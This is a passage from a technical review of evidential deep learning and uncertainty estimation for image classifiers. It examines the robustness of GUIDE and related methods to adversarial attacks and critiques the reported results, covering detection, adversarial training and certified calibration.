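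Recent work on evidential learning mostly tries to repair the method. *Bi-level Meta-Policy Control for Dynamic Uncertainty Calibration in Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) accepts that a badly chosen $\lambda$ or starting distribution can harm both accuracy and calibration, and uses a small network to adjust $\lambda$ and the distribution during training. This removes a manual choice, but the uncertainty then depends on what the small network was rewarded for. *Evidential Transformation Network* argues for keeping the Dirichlet output because the usual alternatives, such as averaging several networks, are often too resource-intensive to deploy.

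Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, go further and replace the Dirichlet distribution. They trained an ordinary evidential model on a mixture of clean and deliberately ambiguous digits, then tested it on images of clothing. Uncertainty due to missing knowledge should be lowest for the clean digits and highest for the clothing, but the scores for ambiguous digits and clothing overlapped heavily, and even some clean digits scored high.

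Yoon and Kim attribute the problem to the shape of the Dirichlet distribution. For a handwritten digit that could be a 3 or an 8, a Dirichlet distribution with plenty of evidence for both puts most of its weight near 50–50. They replace it with a weighted mixture of Dirichlet distributions, one per class, which can have one peak near "certainly a 3" and another near "certainly an 8". Their model also learns its starting distribution from the data, whereas ordinary evidential models fix it in advance. Yoon and Kim report that the model puts the three groups in the right order and that its uncertainty falls as the training set grows, which is the behaviour the critics found missing.

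GUIDE has not been tested on ambiguous digits, and its design gives some reason to expect it to do poorly on them. The penalty trains it to assign less evidence to any digit that noise has made hard to read, so it could assign as little evidence to a messy 3 that might be an 8 as to an image of a shoe.

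## Whether the learned uncertainty carries over to unseen attacks, 2021–2026

GUIDE's meta-model was trained only on images speckled with black and white pixels, but it also became less certain about pictures of clothing. Attacks are a harder test than a fixed dataset of clothing because an attacker can search for inputs on which a particular model's uncertainty fails.

### Four tests of increasing difficulty

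The easiest test of transfer is a stronger version of the training corruption. A model trained on digits with up to 71% of their pixels replaced could be tested on digits with 90% replaced. A different corruption, such as blur or fog, is a harder test. A blurred image contains no isolated black and white pixels, so a model that has only learned to recognise those would probably not lower its confidence.

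A gradient attack such as PGD is harder still, because it uses the network's weights to find a damaging change to the image that random noise would almost never produce. But the usual version only aims to change the predicted class, and the system may reject the resulting image. An adaptive attack looks for an image that the system misclassifies and that also passes the rejection rule. For example, CCAT's error on MNIST rose from 0.2% under the usual PGD attack to about 7% under an adaptive one.

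Barker and colleagues tested GUIDE with three attacks from Foolbox, a software library for attacking classifiers. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, as GUIDE's training does. FGSM and an $L_2$ version of PGD compute their perturbations from gradients, and GUIDE's training included no such perturbations.

| Test of transfer | GUIDE's nearest test in the preprint |
|---|---|
| A stronger dose of the training noise | Salt-and-pepper noise |
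| Another corruption, such as blur | None |
| A gradient attack on the prediction | FGSM and $L_2$-PGD |
| An adaptive attack on the prediction and the rejection rule | None |

### GUIDE under three attacks

The next table gives the AUROC in percent for separating attacked images from normal digits on the MNIST and FashionMNIST pair. Like GUIDE, Whitebox and EMM attach to a trained classifier, but they train without noise.

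| Attack and strength | Base model | Whitebox | EMM | GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_2$-PGD, 0.1 | 91.50 | 90.70 | 88.66 | 96.07 |
| $L_2$-PGD, 0.5 | 89.68 | 90.93 | 64.02 | 96.72 |
| $L_2$-PGD, 1.0 | 83.67 | 90.95 | 43.82 | 94.67 |
| FGSM, 0.1 | 87.27 | 92.66 | 79.45 | 95.67 |
| FGSM, 0.5 | 88.40 | 95.56 | 91.72 | 94.35 |
| FGSM, 1.0 | 88.23 | 96.92 | 95.36 | 94.19 |
| Salt-and-pepper, 0.1 | 83.60 | 90.42 | 65.32 | 96.05 |
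| Salt-and-pepper, 0.5 | 86.88 | 91.66 | 66.45 | 96.34 |
| Salt-and-pepper, 1.0 | 89.63 | 92.75 | 67.15 | 96.60 |

GUIDE stays above 94% throughout. The $L_2$-PGD rows are the best evidence of transfer, because small computed changes look nothing like speckle. Under FGSM, Whitebox outperforms GUIDE at strengths 0.5 and 1.0, and so does EMM at 1.0, although the confidence intervals overlap. Barker and colleagues write that GUIDE has the highest AUROC for every attack and strength, but it does not at these two FGSM strengths.

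The same strength changes an image by different amounts under different attacks. An $L_2$ perturbation of 1.0 can turn one pixel from black to white, or change every pixel by about 0.036. FGSM changes every pixel by the full strength, so at 1.0 it turns almost the whole image pure black and white. Little of the original picture survives, and the result resembles GUIDE's training noise more than a subtle attack. FGSM at 0.1 is a more informative test, and GUIDE leads Whitebox by three points on it.

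Barker and colleagues do not give a unit for the strength of their salt-and-pepper noise. They describe the attack as replacing a proportion of the pixels. If strength is that proportion, an image at 1.0 would be nothing but noise. But between strengths of 0.1 and 1.0, GUIDE's AUROC changes by only half a point and the evidential head's by 0.2 points, which suggests that even the strongest setting altered few pixels. If so, the table contains only a weak test of salt-and-pepper noise, the corruption closest to GUIDE's training.

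### Attacked clothing or attacked digits

An attack can start from a normal image, such as a digit, or from an unfamiliar one, such as a shoe. The preprint does not specify which kind it used, but its results suggest that the attacks started from unfamiliar images.

The base model's AUROC on attacked images is 83.7% on the FashionMNIST pair (interval 81.4–86.0) and 77.2% on the KMNIST pair (76.3–78.1), although the architecture and attack strength are the same for both. This difference suggests that the attacked images were not digits. If they were, the AUROC would not depend on whether the other dataset in the pair was clothing or Japanese characters.

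The smallest perturbation is another clue. An $L_2$ perturbation of 0.1 spread evenly over a digit changes each pixel by 0.0036, slightly less than one brightness step in an 8-bit image. A detector could hardly tell such a digit from the original 96% of the time, and it shouldn't, since the digit is as readable as before. But a detector should do about as well on a barely changed shoe as on an unchanged one, and GUIDE's AUROC on unchanged clothing is 94.9%.

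*Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution* (Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou, 2025), by the same three researchers, plots the evidence for a FashionMNIST image under an increasingly strong $L_2$-PGD attack. The attack clearly starts from an unfamiliar image and makes an ordinary evidential model treat it as familiar.

If GUIDE's tests worked the same way, the 4.60% of attacked images that it accepts on this pair would all be clothing, which a digit classifier should reject whether or not anyone has perturbed it. The tests would then have left out the standard threat, in which a perturbed 3 passes as an 8, so GUIDE's ability to reject attacked digits would be untested.

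It is also unclear what objective the attack used, because PGD raises the loss for a given label and a shoe has no correct digit. The label may have been the network's own prediction. A weak attack would then lower the network's confidence and make the shoe easier to reject, and only a stronger one would push it into another class with high confidence. This would fit the base model's results, where the AUROC rises from 84.2% without an attack to 91.5% at strength 0.1, then falls to 83.7% at 1.0.

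### Photographs

For the main comparison, Barker and colleagues used $L_2$-PGD with a strength of 1.0 on the digit pairs and 0.1 on the colour pairs. The table gives AUROC in percent before and after the attack, assuming the attacked images come from the unfamiliar dataset. The last column gives the best result for attacked images among the other methods, excluding partial versions of GUIDE.

| Unfamiliar dataset | Base model, before → after | GUIDE, before → after | Best other method, after |
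|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 84.2 → 83.7 | 94.9 → 95.7 | Whitebox, 90.3 |
| KMNIST | 88.3 → 77.2 | 96.7 → 95.8 | Whitebox, 94.4 |
| EMNIST | 85.5 → 82.0 | 91.1 → 93.8 | Whitebox, 92.0 |
| SVHN | 82.0 → 58.0 | 89.4 → 78.1 | Evidential head, 76.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.4 → 65.2 | 71.6 → 76.0 | Whitebox, 76.0 |
| DeepWeeds | 66.8 → 75.8 | 81.6 → 88.6 | ABNN, 86.3 |

GUIDE has the highest average on all six pairs, but its interval overlaps the next method's on all except FashionMNIST. Whitebox, which is trained without noise, comes close to GUIDE on KMNIST and EMNIST and ties it on CIFAR-100, so good results on these attacks do not require a noise curriculum.

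On four of the six pairs, GUIDE's AUROC is higher after the attack. The rise on CIFAR-100, from 71.6% to 76.0%, is well outside the margin of error. An attack meant to get past GUIDE would lower its AUROC. These perturbations apparently made many of the images look more unusual to GUIDE, so the results provide little evidence of how it would handle an attack designed to make them look normal.

SVHN is the exception, and the attack there is tiny. Spread over the 3,072 colour values, an $L_2$ perturbation of 0.1 is an average change of 0.0018, less than half a brightness step. The budget that Stutz and colleagues used for their $L_2$ attacks on CCAT was 20 times larger. Even so, every method in the next table except the evidential head accepted far more of the images after the attack:

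| Method | Normal images accepted | SVHN images accepted | Attacked images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64% | 12% | 66% |
| Whitebox | 70% | 18% | 37% |
| Evidential head | 66% | 24% | 25% |
| GUIDE | 81% | 19% | 48% |

GUIDE accepts 48.04% of the attacked images and the evidential head 24.78%, and these intervals do not overlap. Part of the difference comes from GUIDE's looser threshold, which also accepts more normal images. But on the assumption above, the attack raised GUIDE's acceptance rate by 29 points and the evidential head's by one. The two methods' AUROCs under attack are almost the same (78.07% and 76.78%) because GUIDE's was much higher before the attack and fell 11 points, while the evidential head's fell less than one.

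The abstract's claim of an 80% improvement in attack detection fairly describes the digit results. GUIDE accepts 79% fewer attacked images than EMM on the FashionMNIST pair, 82% fewer on KMNIST and 80% fewer on EMNIST. The reduction is 39% on CIFAR-100, and GUIDE accepts more attacked images than EMM on SVHN (48% against 42%) and DeepWeeds (9.7% against 2.8%). GUIDE brings the share of attacked images accepted below 5% on only one pair, although the preprint states that it does so consistently.

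Training on noisy images with one-hot labels did not help against attacks either. EMM trained on GUIDE's noisy copies scored between 43% and 58%, close to guessing, on every pair except DeepWeeds. The grading of the noise mattered little for GUIDE itself, as with unfamiliar images. On FashionMNIST, the AUROC under attack was 94.6% with two noisy copies of each digit, 95.7% with five and 94.6% with twenty.

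### Two results for one attack

The main results and the appendix both report $L_2$-PGD at strength 1.0 on the FashionMNIST pair, but several methods have different scores:

| Method | Main results | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 83.67 | 83.67 |
| ABNN | 81.81 | 81.81 |
| Whitebox | 90.26 | 90.95 |
| Evidential head | 88.73 | 58.69 |
| EMM | 83.43 | 43.82 |
| GUIDE | 95.72 | 94.67 |

Barker and colleagues don't explain the gap. The base model and ABNN match to the hundredth, so their results probably come from the same runs, while the other methods may have been rerun. A change of uncertainty score could explain some of the gap. With differential entropy in place of mutual information, the evidential head scores 74.8% and EMM 53.0% under this attack, both within range of the appendix figures. But GUIDE scores 98.1% with differential entropy, well above its appendix figure, so a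 change of score wouldn't explain every row.

EMM's 83.43% looks like an outlier, because its figure in the main results is about 56% on both KMNIST and EMNIST under the same attack. GUIDE leads in both versions, but the size of its lead over the older evidential methods depends on which version is right. Its lead over EMM is either 12 or 51 points.

### An attack on GUIDE itself

Barker and colleagues also do not say whether they computed the gradients through the base model alone or through the meta-model as well. Their explanation of one result suggests they included the meta-model. A version of GUIDE that read four layers accepted 7.71% of the attacked images instead of 4.60%, and they attributed this to the attack having more gradients to exploit. An attack on the base model alone would produce the same images whichever layers GUIDE reads.

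Neither version would be adaptive, though, because PGD as they define it raises a classification loss and ignores the amount of evidence. An attacker who knew about GUIDE would go after the evidence directly. Starting from a digit of class $y$, the attack could solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\;\max_{k\ne y}\;\log\alpha_k(x+\delta)$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the meta-model's Dirichlet parameter for class $k$. Raising one wrong class's parameter far enough gives a wrong prediction and a high total evidence together. Starting from a shoe, every class is wrong and the attack can drop the condition on $k$. The attacker needs no special technique, because each step from the pixels to $\alpha$ has usable gradients.

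The exponential in the meta-model's output may make an attack easier. Suppose GUIDE gives an image of a shoe a parameter of 1.2 for each of the ten digits, for a total evidence of 12, and rejects inputs whose total is below 15. Raising one parameter from 1.2 to 5.2 brings the total to 16, so the system accepts the shoe. Since each parameter is one plus an exponential, the corresponding output of the final layer has to rise by about 3. The preprint has no experiment on whether a small perturbation can achieve that.

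GUIDE, like the first networks that Hein and colleagues trained on noise, learns from random noise without searching for the worst image nearby. It could therefore have the same gaps around its training images, where it is confident when it should be uncertain. Its frozen base model was not trained against attacks either, so an attacker can manipulate the features that the meta-model uses.

The results show only that, on the digit pairs, GUIDE's uncertainty holds up against perturbations that were not designed to reduce it. Without a test against an adaptive attack, they can't establish that GUIDE would stop an attacker who knows about it, or that it would do so better than Whitebox or a plain evidential head.

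### Attacks that leave the answer alone

An attacker may also want to corrupt a classifier's uncertainty without changing the predicted class. Galil and El-Yaniv described such an attack in 2021. It lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises that of wrong ones, so accuracy stays the same but confidence becomes useless for deciding which answers to trust.

Suppose a classifier gets eight of ten images right with 90% confidence and two wrong with 60%. A system that rejects the two least confident answers accepts only correct ones. An attack then lowers the confidence to 65% on the eight correct answers and raises it to 85% on the two wrong ones. The accuracy is still 80%, so monitoring it would not reveal the attack. But the system now rejects two correct answers and accepts both wrong ones, so a quarter of the answers it accepts are wrong.

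Such attacks can succeed with smaller perturbations than ordinary ones because they don't have to move an image across the boundary between two classes. Calibration attacks, described in 2024, also keep the predicted class, but they raise the confidence, lower it, or move it in whichever direction takes it furthest from the accuracy.

Ledda (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguishes two goals an attacker can have. In the older scenario, the attacker wants a wrong answer and lowers the uncertainty so that a detector lets it through. Ledda notes that earlier adaptive attacks had easily bypassed detectors that rely on attacked images being more uncertain. GUIDE relies on the same difference. In the scenario Ledda studies, the attacker manipulates the uncertainty, whether or not the answer is right, to disrupt the person or program that uses it. For example,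 raising the uncertainty on every image could overwhelm a human reviewer with readable images.

GUIDE's tests cannot detect when an attack makes the model needlessly uncertain. Their AUROC rises when attacked images get higher uncertainty than normal ones, so an attack that made GUIDE uncertain about legible digits would improve its score, even though a hospital or factory using the system would consider that a failure.

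### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

In 2022 Florian Tramèr proved that any system that robustly rejects attacked images can be turned into a classifier that is robust to perturbations half as large. Rejecting an attacked image is therefore closely related to classifying it correctly, although it seems easier.

Take a clean image $x$ with correct class $y$. Suppose the system answers $y$ on $x$, and either answers $y$ or rejects on every other image within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. An attacker moves $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ and submits the result, $z$. The new classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $z$ for one that the system accepts, and returns the system's answer for that image.

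The search always succeeds, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $z$ and the system accepts it. The search may find another image first, but any image within $\epsilon/2$ of $z$ is at most $\epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon$ from $x$, so the system must answer $y$ if it accepts that image. The new classifier therefore classifies $z$ correctly, along with every other attack within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$.

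This classifier is far too slow to use in practice, because it searches every image within some distance, but it is useful for checking claims about detectors. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained networks of Sarkar, Zhang, Wu, Yu and their colleagues classified between 42% and 55% of images correctly under AutoAttack. If someone reported a detector that handled 90% of images correctly against every attack up to 16/255, the result would imply a classifier that is right on 90% at 8/255. Such a classifier would be a far bigger discovery than the detector, and it is more likely that a better attack would break the detector.

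GUIDE's reported results don't raise this concern, because its budgets are small and a high AUROC against one attack is a much weaker result than correct behaviour on every image within the budget. The concern also applies only to images that have a correct class, which excludes attacked clothing images. But the argument does make it implausible that a few linear layers trained on random speckle could give robust rejection at the budgets used to test adversarial training. If they could, they would also contain the information needed for a robust classifier, without any adversarial training.

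The reduction leaves a factor-of-two gap between the perturbation budgets, so rejection can still be somewhat easier than classification. For example, a system that can reject inputs can be as robust at 8/255 as the best classifier is at 4/255.

### The cost of rejecting barely changed images

Chen and colleagues objected in 2023 that the usual way of scoring these systems counts every rejected attack as a success, so a system can score well by rejecting any image with the slightest change. But the system ought to classify slightly changed images. Changes that small also occur without an attacker, for instance when a program compresses the image.

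CCAT shows how far this can go. On SVHN its threshold was about 60% confidence, and its labels reach that level when

$$0.1+0.9\Big(1-\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\Big)^{10}=0.6$$

which happens at 5.7% of the budget. With a budget of 0.03, that is a change of 0.0017, less than half a brightness step. A network that fitted these labels perfectly would reject attacked images that no person could distinguish from the originals. An attacker who wanted to shut such a system down could have nearly everything sent to a human.

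GUIDE's loss has a similar tendency. On CIFAR-10, the mildest noise causes most of the drop in ideal evidence, even though most photographs are still easy to recognise at that level.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to make the penalty for rejection depend on the size of the perturbation. Rejecting a barely changed image is penalized about as heavily as misclassifying it, and the penalty shrinks as the perturbation grows. A system therefore has to classify small attacks correctly but may reject large ones. A graded target is meant to teach something similar, but to do so its curve has to start flat, as Soft Augmentation's does. CCAT's curve is steepest for small perturbations, where rejection does the most harm.

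### Checking several views of one input

Barker et al. presented conflict-aware evidential deep learning (C-EDL) at ICLR 2026. The method adds a test-time check to an already trained evidential model and needs no noise curriculum.

For each input, C-EDL makes several altered versions that should keep the same label and runs each one through the model. A normal digit should yield similar evidence every time. An attack often depends on the exact pixel values, so the altered versions of an attacked image may disagree. Writing $\alpha_k^{(t)}$ for the parameter of class $k$ in version $t$, one measure of disagreement is

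$$C_{\text{intra}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sigma\big(\alpha_k^{(1)},\dots,\alpha_k^{(T)}\big)}{\mu\big(\alpha_k^{(1)},\dots,\alpha_k^{(T)}\big)+\epsilon}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, $\mu$ the mean and $\epsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. If three versions of an image give the class 7 parameters of 30, 30 and 30, that class contributes nothing. With parameters of 40, 5 and 3, the mean is 16 and the standard deviation 17, so the ratio is about 1.1. A separate measure rises when the model finds strong evidence for two classes at once. C-EDL then reduces the total evidence if the conflict is high.

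C-EDL can help only if the model's evidence differs between the transformed versions of an image. If every version gives strong evidence for the same wrong class, there is no conflict to detect, and an attacker who knows the transformations can search for such an image by raising that class's evidence across all of them. So C-EDL raises the same question as GUIDE about adaptive attacks. It also needs one pass through the model for every version.

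In the C-EDL paper, Barker and colleagues argue that evidential models are vulnerable because they produce their uncertainty in a single pass, so nothing can correct an overconfident mistake. They say the same of later refinements, and find that Smoothed EDL, a 2021 method that steadies predictions against small local changes, remains overconfident under attack. The criticism also applies to GUIDE, which is a single-pass evidential model. The GUIDE paper does not compare it with C-EDL, so there is no direct evidence on whether teaching uncertainty in advance works better than checking for disagreement afterwards, or whether the two would work well together.

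### Adversarial training and the ranking of errors

Ledda and colleagues, whose 2024 paper introduced the term "over-confidence attacks", argue that ordinary adversarial training already protects uncertainty estimates, so no separate method is needed. They reason that a network trained to resist attacks changes its output little within the perturbation budget, so the uncertainty calculated from that output can't change much either. They support this with tests on publicly available robust networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

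Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared a wide range of adversarial training methods using the same networks, image changes and attacks for each. Several methods raised accuracy under attack but made the ranking of uncertainty worse, so the system was less likely to reject wrong answers.

Both findings can be true because they concern different properties. Ledda and colleagues ask how far an attacker can move the uncertainty, while Sournac and colleagues ask whether the wrong answers are the uncertain ones, which matters more to someone deciding what to reject. A network that reported 50% confidence on every image would have stable uncertainty under attack, but its confidence would not help find mistakes.

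Sournac and colleagues score a system by its selective risk, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, at a required level of coverage. If a system accepts 60 of 100 attacked images and gets 12 of those wrong, its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 20%. Rejecting everything doesn't help, because coverage then falls below the required level. This measure partly answers Chen and colleagues' objection and would be a better test of GUIDE than AUROC.

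Their own method, EV-AT, trains an evidential classifier against attacks on its evidence. For each clean image, PGD looks for the perturbation that changes the logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters the most. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EV}}(\alpha,y)+\beta\,D\big(\log\alpha,\;\log\alpha^{\text{adv}}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{EV}}$ is an evidential loss on the clean image, $D$ measures the difference between the clean and attacked outputs, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them.

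Logarithms are useful here because limiting how much they change also limits changes in the class probabilities and the total evidence. If an attack changes no $\log\alpha_k$ by more than $\rho$, every parameter stays within a factor of $e^{\rho}$ of its original value, and so does their sum $S$, the total evidence. Each probability is a parameter divided by $S$, so it stays within a factor of $e^{2\rho}$. With $\rho=0.1$ and $S=100$, the attacked total lies between 90 and 111, and a class with a probability of 60% keeps at least 49%. Training tries to make $\rho$ small, but neither training nor the bound guarantees that it will be small for a new image.

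EV-AT trains the network to give an attacked image the same evidence as the clean one. This is nearly the opposite of CCAT, which trains the network to be less confident as the attack grows. Keeping the evidence the same makes sense for small perturbations, because the right answer can still be recovered from the image. EV-AT also trains on attacks that target the evidence, whereas GUIDE uses random noise.

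Sournac and colleagues report a better trade-off between accuracy and uncertainty than earlier adversarial training methods, based on averages over clean images and AutoAttack. AutoAttack is much stronger than the attacks used on GUIDE, but it aims to change the predicted class and does not directly try to get a wrong answer past the rejection rule, which would be the hardest test. EV-AT also requires training the whole classifier, so it cannot be used as an add-on to a frozen model.

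### Bounds that hold for every attack

Certified calibration computes a limit on how bad a model's calibration can become under any perturbation up to a given size, whereas an experiment can only show that particular attacks failed.

One way to get such a limit is randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and averages the classifier's outputs. The averaged probability can change only slowly as the image moves. If it is $p$ for some class and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then after any $L_2$ perturbation of size $r$ the new probability $p'$ satisfies

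$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac r\sigma\Big)\;\le\;p'\;\le\;\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac r\sigma\Big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $p=80\%$, $\sigma=0.25$ and $r=0.1$, the size of the attack on GUIDE's colour datasets, the probability stays between 67% and 89%. The class can't change, because 67% is more than all the others could have together.

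Suppose a smoothed classifier is 80% confident on each of 100 images and gets 80 right. No attack of that size can push its average confidence below 67% or above 89%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy can't exceed 13 points. This limit holds even if the attacker knows everything about the system. Results for GUIDE, C-EDL or EV-AT under a particular attack can't establish such a guarantee.

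The limits widen quickly as the perturbation grows. At $r=0.5$, twice the noise level, the same calculation allows any probability from 12% to 99.8%, which is almost no guarantee. More noise narrows the range but makes the image harder to classify, and the averaging takes many passes through the network for every input. The guarantee covers only perturbed versions of images on which someone has measured the accuracy, so it does not make a classifier uncertain about unfamiliar images, such as a picture of a shoe.
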